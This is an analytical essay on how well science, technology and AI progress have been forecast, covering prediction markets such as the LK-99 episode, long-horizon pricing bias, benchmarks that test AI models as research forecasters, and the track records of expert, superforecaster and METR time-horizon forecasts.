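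US intelligence agencies had an internal market in which staff with security clearances traded. In 2018 Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner compared its forecasts with analysts' reports on the same questions. The reports expressed likelihoods in words, so other analysts read them and estimated the probabilities they implied. The market was more accurate, though some of its advantage may be due to errors in those estimates, which counted against the reports. The result suggests that an agency that already has analysts could gain from asking its staff for numerical forecasts. It doesn't show that a market could replace the analysts, because the traders could read their reports.

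### The superconductor that wasn't

Several public platforms now host questions about science and technology. Metaculus users state probabilities and earn points, Manifold users trade play money, and Polymarket users trade real money. The platforms' overall records look good but don't show how well their users forecast science. Servan-Schreiber (2026), in *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi*, found that prices on the Hypermind platform were within about one percentage point of the observed frequencies across 1,141 markets since 2014. Hypermind produced the report itself, and the figure pools all subjects. *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* criticizes the big exchanges for mostly producing odds on basketball players and the price of bitcoin.

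In July 2023, a group in Seoul claimed that LK-99, a compound of lead, copper, phosphorus and oxygen, was a superconductor at room temperature and normal pressure, which would let it carry electricity without loss or cooling. Whether the claim was true became the forecasting crowds' most famous scientific question. Videos of half-floating flakes spread online, and theorists published a simulation that seemed encouraging. At the start of August, traders on Manifold briefly put the chance that the claim was true at around one in two. Then laboratories that had made their own samples reported no superconductivity, and others traced the sudden drop in LK-99's resistance to an impurity, copper sulphide. By mid-August, the market probability was close to zero.

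The market's price for LK-99 was badly wrong at its peak, though people often cite the episode as a success because the price corrected within weeks. Scientists have announced many room-temperature superconductors, and none has held up. A forecaster who ignored the videos and stayed at 5% would have had a squared error of 0.0025, against 0.25 for the crowd at the peak. The price corrected quickly mostly because the ingredients were cheap and the recipe was public, so dozens of laboratories could test the claim at once. Traders would not get such quick results for a claim that needs a new particle accelerator to test. Nobody was trading on LK-99 before the announcement, so traders were judging an existing claim rather than predicting a breakthrough.

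### Money that waits for years

Prediction markets can do well on questions that resolve the next day, as *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature* (2026) shows. Questions about breakthroughs may take decades to resolve, and traders' money is tied up until then.

Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, gives the example of a trader who can pay 50 cents for a contract that pays $1 if an event happens, and who believes the event has a 60% chance. If the contract resolves tomorrow, the expected profit of 10 cents is excellent. If it resolves in five years, the trader could instead put the 50 cents in a bond at 4% and have 61 cents for certain.

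The effect is much worse for unlikely events, because a trader correcting a price that is too high must pay nearly a dollar to receive a dollar if the event doesn't happen. Suppose everyone knows that an event has a 2% chance of happening, and traders can earn 4% a year elsewhere. The table gives the lowest and highest prices at which nobody would gain by trading.

| Time until the answer | Lowest stable price | Highest stable price |
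|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.0 cents | 2.3 cents |
| 1 year | 1.9 cents | 5.8 cents |
| 5 years | 1.6 cents | 19.5 cents |
| 10 years | 1.4 cents | 34 cents |

Someone who reads a ten-year price of 20 cents as a 20% chance could be wrong by a factor of ten, even if every trader is rational and well informed. Maresca cites a 2013 study that found this bias in real prices. It covered 1,787 markets on Intrade, an Irish exchange, and found that prices were accurate near the deadline but 4.7 to 10.9 percentage points too close to 50% for distant events. For an event with a true chance of 2%, an error that large would be several times the true chance.

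Hanson's historical example has the same weakness. Alfred Wegener proposed continental drift in 1915, and geologists accepted it in the 1960s. Hanson imagines Wegener offering to bet on the theory at 20 cents on the dollar. But 20 cents invested at 4% grows to $1.42 in 50 years, more than the $1 the bet would pay. Even if Wegener was certain he was right, he would have earned more from a bond, unless the price of the bet rose early enough for him to sell.

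The obvious remedy is to pay interest on the money in open bets. Kalshi, a large US exchange, began doing so in October 2024 and Polymarket in September 2025, too recently for anyone to have measured the effect on long-dated prices. Maresca simulated the effect, using AI models as traders and events whose true probabilities were known. Lengthening the wait from four days to two years worsened the pricing bias by only 0.72 percentage points. Paying interest removed about 83% of the loss of accuracy and raised the share of their wealth that traders put into the market from 17% to 62%.

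The simulated bias was far smaller than the bias on Intrade, which Maresca takes to mean that earlier work may have overstated the problem. But it could equally mean that AI traders are more patient and rational than people. The simulation also gave traders equal information at both horizons, while real forecasters know much less about distant events. Interest helps offset the cost of waiting, but it doesn't improve forecasters' knowledge of those events.

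Software can also release some of the money tied up in bets. A trader who pays $7 for a contract worth $10 if an event happens, and later $3 for one worth $10 if it doesn't, is sure to get $10 back. Many markets would hold that money until the answer was known, but SciCast's software let the trader bet it on something else immediately.

Forecasting platforms can also close before their long-range questions resolve. *How to Determine the Probability of the Higgs Boson Detection* (2009) recommended Intrade's contracts, arguing that nobody could say which physicists a poll should ask. Intrade closed in 2013. It had also listed contracts on whether a supersymmetric particle would be found by 2010, 2011 or 2013, as *Immanuel Kant on Supersymmetry* (2010) describes. Many physicists expected one, but none has been found yet. RAND has shut down its crowd forecasting platform, which covered technology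 as well as geopolitics, leaving only an archive. An organisation that wants a forecast for 2040 would do better to ask a series of questions about earlier steps that should resolve within a year or two, and to link them to the 2040 question as SciCast did.

### Prizes and insiders

SciCast paid its users mainly in points. Laskey and colleagues found that small payments for activity made trading spike sharply, while badges and thank-you notes had little effect. Prizes for accuracy reward good forecasting more directly, but they can distort forecasts if only the top places win money. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* points out that finishing among the top few is a different goal from being accurate, especially when there are few questions. In SciCast's contest, 15th place was worth ten times as much as 16th, and someone in 200th place near the end had nothing to lose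 by making wild bets.

The NGS2 survey avoided this problem cheaply. The organisers picked one participant and one hypothesis at random and paid that participant $100 × (1 − the squared error of their answer). Every answer had the same chance of counting and nobody's payment depended on anyone else's, so participants did best by answering honestly.

Insiders are a harder problem because forecasters want their information. Hanson's neutrino laboratory is an insider, and his scheme depends on its trading before it publishes. Its trades make the price more accurate, but the chance to trade also gives it a reason to delay publishing until it has finished buying. Other traders, who expect to lose to insiders, may leave, and then insiders have nobody to profit from. A sponsor's subsidy helps because the losses then fall partly on someone willing to pay for information.

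In a prediction market, people who can change the outcome are a greater danger than people who only know it in advance. A researcher who has bet that a finding won't replicate could run the replication carelessly, and a judge who has bet could interpret an ambiguous question in whichever way pays them most. Organisers should bar both from trading, and publish each question's wording and the judge's name before the first bet.

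## Using AI models to forecast research

An AI model can answer thousands of forecasting questions in an afternoon, while recruiting traders or panellists takes weeks. In 2026, several teams tested whether AI models can forecast research well.

In *Predicting the Future of AI with AI*, Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues (2022) extracted 64,719 concepts from the titles and abstracts of 143,000 AI papers and linked two concepts if one paper mentioned both. *Network-based link prediction of scientific concepts* (2022) describes the 2021 Science4Cast contest, in which entrants received a million pairs of concepts that no paper had joined by 2017 and ranked them by the chance that one would by 2020. The winning entry, presented in *Predicting Research Trends in Artificial Intelligence with Gradient Boosting Decision Trees* (Lu, 2022), combined two machine-learning methods. Given one pair that researchers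 later joined and one that they didn't, the best methods ranked the joined pair higher up to 93% of the time. But researchers joined only 1–3% of the pairs. At 2%, a typical method with that accuracy would catch 85% of the joined pairs and wrongly flag 15% of the others, so only about one in ten flagged pairs would be correct. *Predicting New Research Directions in Materials Science using Large Language Models* (Marwitz, Colsmann and colleagues, 2025) later combined such networks with language models. These methods predict which ideas researchers will try, but they don't predict whether the research will succeed.

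### Whether, how and when

Wu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI*, asked six language models about results directly. Their test, CUSP, covers 4,760 results that appeared between January 2024 and March 2026. The natural science results come from *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the AI results come from lists of popular papers and benchmark leaderboards. CUSP includes up to four kinds of question about each result.

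One result from December 2025 was that a new kind of opioid-receptor drug strengthens pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without increasing side effects. When asked whether anyone would show this by that month, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 answered no. It also picked the wrong approach from a list of four and guessed that the finding would arrive in November 2029. The table shows how the model did on all events after August 2025, when its training data end.

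| Question | GPT-5.4 | Simple comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Which of four technical approaches will succeed? | 79% right | 25% by guessing |
| What method would you propose? | 5.0 out of 10 overall, 3.3 for resemblance to the real method | None |
| Will someone show this by a given month? | 49% right | 50% for always answering no |
| In which month will it appear? | 9.5 months late on average; 0.27 on a scale where 1 is the exact month | 0.86 for always naming the events' average date |

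Wu and colleagues report that always answering no would have scored 57%, higher than any model. That figure is not comparable with GPT-5.4's 49%. The 57% is the share of all 6,411 yes-or-no questions whose answer is no (3,656 of them), while the 49% is the average of the model's accuracy on the "yes" questions and its accuracy on the "no" questions. Always answering no would score exactly 50% on that second measure, so GPT-5.4 did no better than chance, but not clearly worse.

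The "no" questions are also odd because they come from altered findings rather than failed projects. An AI model changed a real finding, for example by adding a condition, and the answer counted as no if the original abstract didn't support the altered version. But a claim can be true without appearing in a particular abstract. In 2024 a paper in *Science* reported that interactions between metal atoms dominate the effect of the supporting oxide in certain catalysts. The altered version added the condition that the particles be smaller than 2 nanometres. With web access, GPT-5.4 found the paper and answered yes, which counted as an error, although according to the abstract the theory covers nanoparticles and even single atoms.

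Wu and colleagues repeated the test on 500 events with unrestricted web search, so the models could look up the published answers. GPT-5.4 then got 96% of the questions about approaches right, but only 60% of the yes-or-no questions, on which the best of the four models tested this way scored 78%. If models do this badly with the answers available, much of their failure on the yes-or-no questions must come from the wording, or from careless reading of it, rather than from a lack of foresight.

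The "yes" questions have a different problem, because they all come from successes. Almost no narrow claim someone could make about next year's science will come true by a set month, so a sensible forecaster gives such a claim a probability of a few percent at most. But in CUSP, 43% of the yes-or-no questions have the answer yes. GPT-5.4 cited the low base rate in its answer about the opioid drugs and was marked wrong. A funder needs to know how a model judges the projects people attempt, including the ones that fail, but CUSP leaves out the failed projects.

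Selection also explains part of the lateness. If a set of advances arrives evenly over the three years from 2025 to 2027, a forecaster who knows this and predicts mid-2026 for each one has an average error of zero. But a test that ends in March 2026 can include only the early arrivals, whose average date is mid-August 2025, so the same forecaster would look 10.5 months late. The rule of always naming the average date looks more accurate than it should, because only someone who already knew when the events had happened could use it, and because all the events after GPT-5.4's cutoff fell within seven months, which kept the rule's errors small.

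GPT-5.4's predicted dates were still poor. About 46% missed by more than two years, so the average error could be as low as 9.5 months only if some dates were far too early. There is also a little evidence that models' forecasts are late even without any selection. The record on OSWorld-Verified, a test of operating a computer, was 79.6% in April 2026, and Wu and colleagues asked models when an AI system would reach 83%. A system did so in May, earlier than every model had predicted.

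The models' best result was 79%, for choosing an approach. Memory explains little of it, since GPT-5.4 did only about four points better on events from before its cutoff. The wording of the options may explain more, because an AI model wrote the wrong ones. Human checkers accepted only 86% of the multiple-choice questions that had passed an automatic screen. Showing a model the four options without the problem would test how often it can pick the real one from style alone. Models did much worse when they had to propose a method themselves. From GPT-4o, released in 2024, to GPT-5.4, the score for specific detail rose from 2.9 to 6.2, but the score for resemblance to the method that worked rose only from 2.2 to 3.3.

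People given the same evidence as GPT-4o did better than it on questions about 100 AI results, scoring 73% to its 52.5% on yes-or-no questions and 67% to its 40% on questions about approaches. This does not show that people beat current models, because GPT-5.4 got 82% of CUSP's AI questions about approaches right, though not on the same 100 events. The participants also answered after the events and had to skip any they recognised, so some may have known more than they realised.

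### Writing next year's papers

Other researchers have tested whether models can come up with the ideas themselves. *PreScience* (Ajith, Singh and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built from 98,000 AI papers. In one task, a model receives the most influential references of a real later paper and writes its title and abstract, and another model scores their similarity to the originals from 1 to 10. GPT-5 averaged 5.6, compared with 4.3 for simply submitting the abstract of one of the references, chosen at random. The newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did no better than GPT-5. The task is also easier than real forecasting, because nobody has the reference list of a paper that doesn't exist yet. When models had to find those references themselves, knowing only the authors, the best scored 0.15 on a ranking scale where 1 is perfect.

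Another task, which would matter more to a funder, was to predict how each of 202 topics' share of papers would change over the next year. Extending the past trend explained 15% of the variation between topics, and a rule based on the authors' citation records explained 17%. The sum of a topic's recent citations had the highest correlation with the actual changes, 0.61, so it could help rank topics, much as the citation-based detectors do, but its estimates of the size of the changes were far off. Ajith and colleagues tried only simple rules on this task, so it is unknown how well language models would do.

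The researchers also chained several tasks together to simulate a year of AI research, adding each day's invented papers to the literature that later ones built on. The invented papers were less varied than real ones and grew more alike over the year. This came mainly from the language model that wrote the abstracts, since the simulated teams and references were more varied than real ones. The Allen Institute for AI, which led the work, also reported in its announcement, *PreScience* (2026), that citations were hardest to predict for highly cited papers. Both results are bad signs for forecasting breakthroughs, which are unusual almost by definition.

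Li, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*, had models read a topic's recent papers and propose five ideas, then checked whether papers from roughly the next three months matched them. They tested 52 topics at 12 monthly dates. GPT-4.1 had at least one match in 76% of cases when it first summarized the literature, and in 49% when it worked from recent abstracts. Qwen2.5-14B, a small open model, reached 95%.

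Qwen's lead is hard to interpret because its ideas were vaguer. A model that rated the ideas without seeing any outcomes scored Qwen's about 6.5 on a 12-point scale of generality, against 3.6 for GPT-4.1's. Among all the ideas it rated, the broadest group matched later papers 41% of the time and the narrowest 21%. Vague predictions are easier to match, which was also the weakness of the 1964 forecast of "reliable weather forecasts", but here the problem extends across thousands of predictions. None of the 21 set-ups simply restated the most popular recent papers, and without that baseline it is unclear whether the models were forecasting at all.

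Training language models on past papers somewhat improves how closely their research proposals match later papers. In *Learning to Predict Future-Aligned Research Proposals with Language Models*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained models on 2024 conference papers and scored each proposal by its similarity to the closest 2025 paper. The trained models scored 4.6% to 10.6% higher than models that were only prompted. But the researchers gave every model a research question from a real 2025 paper, and choosing the question is a large part of forecasting research. Given only the question, the largest model scored 62.6 out of 100, almost the same as the 63.0 it scored when it also had background papers.

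Wen, Ma and Liang (2026), in *Priced Guidance*, tested much newer models and measured how much help a model needs to reach a real idea. The model poses multiple-choice questions and gives a probability to every answer. A guide who knows the target paper picks the right answer, which counts as −log₂(p) bits of help, where p is the probability the model gave that answer. If the model gave 30% to computer vision and the paper is about computer vision, the guide's answer counts as 1.74 bits. In an illustration with ResNet, a well-known neural network design, the answers total 7.38 bits. If the model had picked answers at random according to its own probabilities, it would have reached the idea on average at least once in 2^7.38, or about 167, attempts.

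On 87 popular deep-learning papers from May to September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 needed a median of 69.9 bits of information to reach a paper's idea, and a mixture of three models needed 55.8. The first figure implies that Claude's chance of reaching the idea unaided is at least about one in 10²¹. The true chance could be higher because a model can reach the same idea by many routes. The opening questions also place each paper in a fixed tree of 3,035 topics and give every option equal odds, so a model gets no credit there for knowing which topics are likely to be active. The method could still help test how well models anticipate breakthroughs. If papers that later prove important take more bits than ordinary ones, models are worse at anticipating the papers funders want.

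### Picking the better experiment

Models do better when they choose between given options. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained a small model to pick which of two methods had scored higher on a public leaderboard. It got 77.1% of the pairs right, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A pair counted as right only if the model picked the correct method whichever was listed first, so random guessing would score 25%.

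However, the training and test ideas came from the same years and mostly the same leaderboards, so the small model could learn which families of methods had tended to win, which a forecaster wouldn't know in advance. On pairs from outside language processing with results from 2024 or later, the small model's accuracy fell to 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5's 46.0%.

The newest evidence comes from machine-learning experiments that take hours rather than years. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) had AI models propose 288 changes to programs for eight past data-science contests, ran the changes, and asked five models to predict each new score. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, correctly predicting whether the score would rise or fall 82% of the time. Its predictions had an R² of 0.49, meaning they shared about half their variation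 with the results. R² was 0.38 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.13 for Kimi K3, an open-weight model. If gains follow a bell curve, picking the idea Opus 5.5 ranks first would yield on average 70% (the square root of 0.49) of the gain from the best idea. But accuracy varied widely between contests. Astra's R² was 0.81 on one and 0.02 on another.

The 82% may overstate the models' forecasting ability, because half of the changes came from a request to make the score worse, and a predictor may recognise some of those. A fairer baseline would be the accuracy of a reader who guesses only what each change was meant to do.

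When Opus 5.5 predicted a gain of 1, the actual gain averaged about 0.8, and for Kimi K3 it averaged about 0.6, so someone acting on these predictions should shrink them rather than enlarge them. Bansal and colleagues conclude that every model underestimates large changes, because when the actual gain was 1, Opus 5.5 predicted only 0.61 on average. But any forecaster with incomplete information shows this pattern, since the largest gains are partly luck. The 0.8 is the slope of actual gains on predicted gains, which equals R² divided by the slope of predicted gains on actual gains, or 0.49/0.61.

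### Ordinary questions and breakthroughs

AI systems have done much better on ordinary forecasting questions. They took the top two places in the September 2026 Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines and which no AI had won before (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, 2026). Metaculus also compares teams of professional forecasters with teams of the best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. Their lead had been 20 points in spring 2025.

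Some of the roughly 1,000 questions in the ForecastBench benchmark come from prediction markets, so a model can answer them by copying the market price. The questions about future values of data series are a better test of a model's own forecasting.

Nobody seems to have tested the same current models on both ordinary questions and breakthroughs under the same rules, so it is uncertain how much skill carries over. Some loss is likely. Ordinary questions, such as those about elections or prices, usually come due within months and have many past parallels, and fresh news keeps changing the odds, so a model that reads quickly and knows the base rates can do very well. For a breakthrough, the decisive news is often an unpublished result in one laboratory. CUSP offers some evidence of this. On events after its cutoff, GPT-5.4 scored 0.24 for dates without search, 0.31 with search limited to earlier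 pages, and 0.75 with open search. Wu and colleagues treat the gap between the last two figures as a shortcoming in forecasting, but part of it must be a limit on any forecaster, because nobody can work out the exact month of a publication from older papers.

Good calibration alone also won't help a funder choose among candidates for a breakthrough. Many ordinary forecasting questions have answers that are fairly obvious to a well-informed reader, and a model can build a strong record on those without having to find one success among 50 candidates.

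### Running a fair test

For a fair test, organisers should write the questions before anyone knows the answers. They should draw the questions from lists of work in progress, such as registered clinical trials, funded projects and open problems, so that failures appear as often as they do in real research. As in an expert survey, each question needs a threshold, a deadline and someone to judge the outcome.

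Human and machine forecasters should then all answer on the same day from the same dated documents. If the answers don't exist yet, live web search is fine as long as every forecaster has it. In a backtest, live search invalidates the result, as the jump from 0.31 to 0.75 shows, and even a search limited by date can reveal the outcome. Li and colleagues recommend freezing forecasts before collecting the papers that will test them, which also deals with the risk that a model saw those papers in training.

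All forecasters should be compared against the same baselines, which should be calculable without the finished results. Good candidates are the past success rate for each type of project, an extrapolation of the existing trend, and forecasts from the previous year's model. Judges could compare each open-ended idea with papers from the year before and the year after the forecast, without knowing which year each paper came from. If a model's ideas match the earlier papers as well as the later ones, they describe the existing field rather than forecast new research.

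The test also has to be large. Suppose 10% of projects succeed, and a good model can sort them into two equal groups with true chances of 3% and 17%. This would help a funder, since projects in one group are almost six times as likely to succeed as those in the other. But the model's Brier score would be 0.085, only slightly better than the 0.090 for a baseline that gives every project a 10% chance. Detecting that difference reliably takes about 540 independent questions. A test with 100, the number of events in CUSP's comparison with people, would usually miss it.

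## How well AI progress itself has been forecast

Forecasts of AI progress are easier to check than most. Researchers publish benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers, and AI companies compete to report the best result. A forecaster can name a score and a date and learn within a year or two how far off the guess was. Since 2021 several groups have collected such forecasts. Most were too low, some by a wide margin. Forecasts about the use of AI outside tests have erred in both directions.

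### Two years of benchmark contests

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group at the University of California, Berkeley, offered $5,000 a question for forecasts of the best AI score on four benchmarks. Forecasters on the platform Hypermind gave probabilities for what the record would be at the end of June in each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the benchmarks were MATH, which consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU, which consists of multiple-choice exams from high school to postgraduate level. The other two test whether a system can recognise actions in video clips and whether it can still classify images altered to fool it.

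*AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the forecasters expected the MATH record to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it rose to 50.3%. They expected 57.1% on MMLU, and the record reached about 68%. Both results fell in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions. Progress on video was somewhat faster than forecast, and progress on altered images was somewhat slower.

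The MATH forecast for June 2022 missed partly because of unlucky timing. Google published its 50.3% result on the day the forecasts came due, and the previous record was about 7%. If Google had waited a day, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. The forecast for June 2025 is a better test. It was just over 50%, which Steinhardt had thought surprisingly high in 2021, and Google reached that score three years early.

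More careful forecasters did little better. Steinhardt paid about $2,500 to Samotsvety, a group with a good forecasting record, to predict the 2026 MATH score, and they gave only about a 25% chance that it would exceed 50.3%. Hypermind's software limited how wide a distribution people could enter, which made some of them look more overconfident than they were. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, thought there was a 40% chance that this limit explained the MMLU miss, but that it was very unlikely to explain the MATH miss.

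Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for June 2023 and published his reasoning. He listed ways the MATH score could improve, such as larger models and more mathematical training data, and estimated how much each would add. The top MATH score reached 69.6%, slightly below his median, while the top MMLU score was above his median but well within his range. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) ranked himself level with the Metaculus crowd, followed by a group of AI experts, superforecasters and then Hypermind. He was grading himself on two questions, and he judged the experts and superforecasters against Metaculus's later forecast for 2024 because that year's results weren't available yet.

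The two years together show why it is hard to learn from a surprise. Percentage scores level off near 100%, so forecasters often use the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), instead. On that scale, the MATH score rose from −2.60 to 0.01 in the first year and to 0.83 in the second. A forecaster who expected the first year's pace to continue would have predicted 93% for June 2023, which was more than 20 points too high.

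### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease in 2022. By 2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI outcomes, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
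|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

The squared error on the Olympiad question alone is 0.95 for the superforecasters and 0.84 for the experts, where the worst possible is 1. Better language models drove all four misses, so they aren't separate pieces of evidence. Anyone who underrated language models in 2022 was going to miss all four questions.

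The experts may have done better on AI partly because they were optimistic about technology in general. They were also more optimistic than the superforecasters about climate technology, and there their forecasts were less accurate. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Plants that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

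Individual participants comfortably beat a sample of educated members of the public, but failed to beat either of two simple rules, "no change" and "the trend continues". Such rules suited many of the questions, which concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. "No change" must have done badly on the AI scores, which moved a long way, so its overall success came from other subjects. A funder who chose it for its average performance would also have used it to forecast AI progress, where it was weakest.

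Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, roughly the gap between an average participant and one at the 84th percentile. There was weak evidence that the medians were more accurate than a forecast of no change, and no evidence that they were more accurate than extrapolating the trend. Medians did not correct the AI forecasts because they remove errors that differ from person to person, not errors that nearly everyone shares.

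The organisers also hoped to learn whose views about distant risks to trust, but accuracy on the 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of those risks.

### Surveys of AI researchers

The best-known surveys ask AI researchers when machines will outperform humans at every task. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) report that the median answer moved from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The date for the full automation of all jobs moved from 2164 to 2116.

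A predicted date that moves 13 years closer in 12 months cannot have been based on much evidence, although some change was reasonable because ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Rephrasing a question without changing its definition can shift the answers by 10 to 15 years, about as much as a year of news did. The 2023 respondents also expected all jobs to be automated 69 years after machines outperform humans at every task, although a job is arguably just a collection of tasks.

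Nobody can check the 2047 forecast yet, but the same surveys also asked about nearer milestones. In 2016 the median respondent expected AI to write good high-school essays by 2026, and by early 2023 schools were banning ChatGPT because pupils were handing in its work. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave at least an even chance that an AI could download and fine-tune a language model unaided by 2028. By the end of 2025, AI had passed the human baseline on RE-Bench, METR's set of machine-learning tasks, one of which is fine-tuning the language model GPT-2. That isn't exactly the survey's milestone, but it suggests that the researchers' forecast was again too late.

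In spring 2026, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) forecast when artificial general intelligence would arrive. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median expert forecast of 2050, assuming that such a system will exist by 2100, which the experts thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the median is the year by which 62.5% of the conditional probability has accumulated (0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5). Interpolating between 2050 and the experts' 75% point of 2065 puts that year around 2057.

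### Forecasts for 2025

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked its followers to forecast AI progress in 2025, and 421 responded. Half of them thought machines would surpass humans at every task by 2030, so they expected much faster progress than most researchers did. The table compares their median forecasts with the results in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

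| Question | Starting value | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks, human baseline = 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
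| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

This is by far the best record so far. The starting values make it look a little better than it was, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and some respondents knew that o3 had already scored 24% on FrontierMath and 71.7% on SWE-bench. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close, but that was before the result was corrected from 66.3% to 72.6%.

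Respondents' written reasons help explain the largest benchmark miss, on Cybench. Many expected companies to avoid reporting high scores that would make their models look dangerous, and others judged the tasks hard without extending the trend. Respondents made a similar mistake about OpenAI's ratings of the risks its models pose. The median forecaster gave a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks would rise to "high", and it did. The ratings for cybersecurity (60%) and autonomy (65%) also rose. The Brier score across the three questions was 0.26, about the same as forecasting 50% on each.

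The low revenue forecast is harder to blame on the survey. The starting figure was a few months out of date, but tripling the correct figure, $6.4 billion, would still have given only $19.2 billion, and revenue grew nearly fivefold.

LEAP's panel, which includes many people with no special interest in rapid AI, did worse at the end of the same year when it forecast scores on the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert forecast 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed.

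A reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems. The leading models had each solved one, the forecast for 2026 amounted to two, and GPT-5.2 solved five. A score of 5 out of 15 is compatible with a true ability anywhere from 12% to 62%, so it measures progress only roughly. The panel was still too cautious, because forecasting that four more problems would take five years makes sense only if there is reason to expect AI to barely improve.

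### METR's time horizon and the choice of window

METR's time horizon became the most widely watched trend in AI because it puts ability in units that people understand. METR times skilled people on software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks, runs each model about six times on every task, and fits a curve for the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^k).

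Here h is the 50% time horizon and k sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, which implies that k was about 0.8. The same curve would put its 99% horizon at roughly half a minute, so a long 50% horizon doesn't mean that a model can be left unsupervised on shorter tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that it doesn't report 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks.

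In March 2025 the best model had a time horizon of about an hour, and METR found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, it would reach about 7 hours by November 2026. If it doubled every four months, it would reach about 32 hours. The actual figure was up to 27 hours, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

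The doubling time depends on which models are included in the fit and which tasks they attempt. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three windows, on both its original tasks and a revised set. The table adds the horizon that each doubling time would imply after 20 months, starting from one hour.

| Models in the fit | Doubling time, original tasks | Implied horizon | Doubling time, revised tasks | Implied horizon |
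|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 9 hours | 196 days | 9 hours |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 13 hours | 131 days | 25 hours |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 48 hours | 89 days | 117 hours |

With the same method, the forecast time horizon ranges from 9 to 117 hours depending on the period used to fit the trend. The longest period gives the lowest forecast, 9 hours, because progress sped up around 2024 and the earlier years lower the average growth rate. A short period captures the speedup but relies on only a few models. METR rounds the 196-day doubling time to seven months, which alone lowers the 9-hour forecast to 7 hours.

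Nobody could have made these forecasts in March 2025, because the fits include models from later that year, so the 27-hour result is weaker support for the trend since 2023 than it appears. A fairer test starts in January 2026, when METR published the fits. The leading model then was Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, with a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes. Extending the revised-task trends for a year gives 19 hours from the longest window, 36 from the middle one and 90 from the shortest. The longest window came closest, and the shortest gave a forecast more than three times the actual result.

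Both comparisons are imperfect because METR changed its test tasks. It regarded measurements above 16 hours on the revised tasks as unreliable, and the 27 hours comes from a newer, harder set. Kinniment and colleagues put the current doubling time at about 3.6 months, which would have turned one hour into 47 over the 20 months. The most likely explanations for the gap between 47 and 27 hours are that progress sped up partway through or that the new tasks lower every model's figure. The starting point was also uncertain, since METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from under 3 hours to over 12. Going from the bottom of that range to the top would take about nine months at the middle doubling time.

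When METR revised its set of tasks, its trend became steeper even without new models, because its time-horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks in the revised set and estimated how long the rest would take them.

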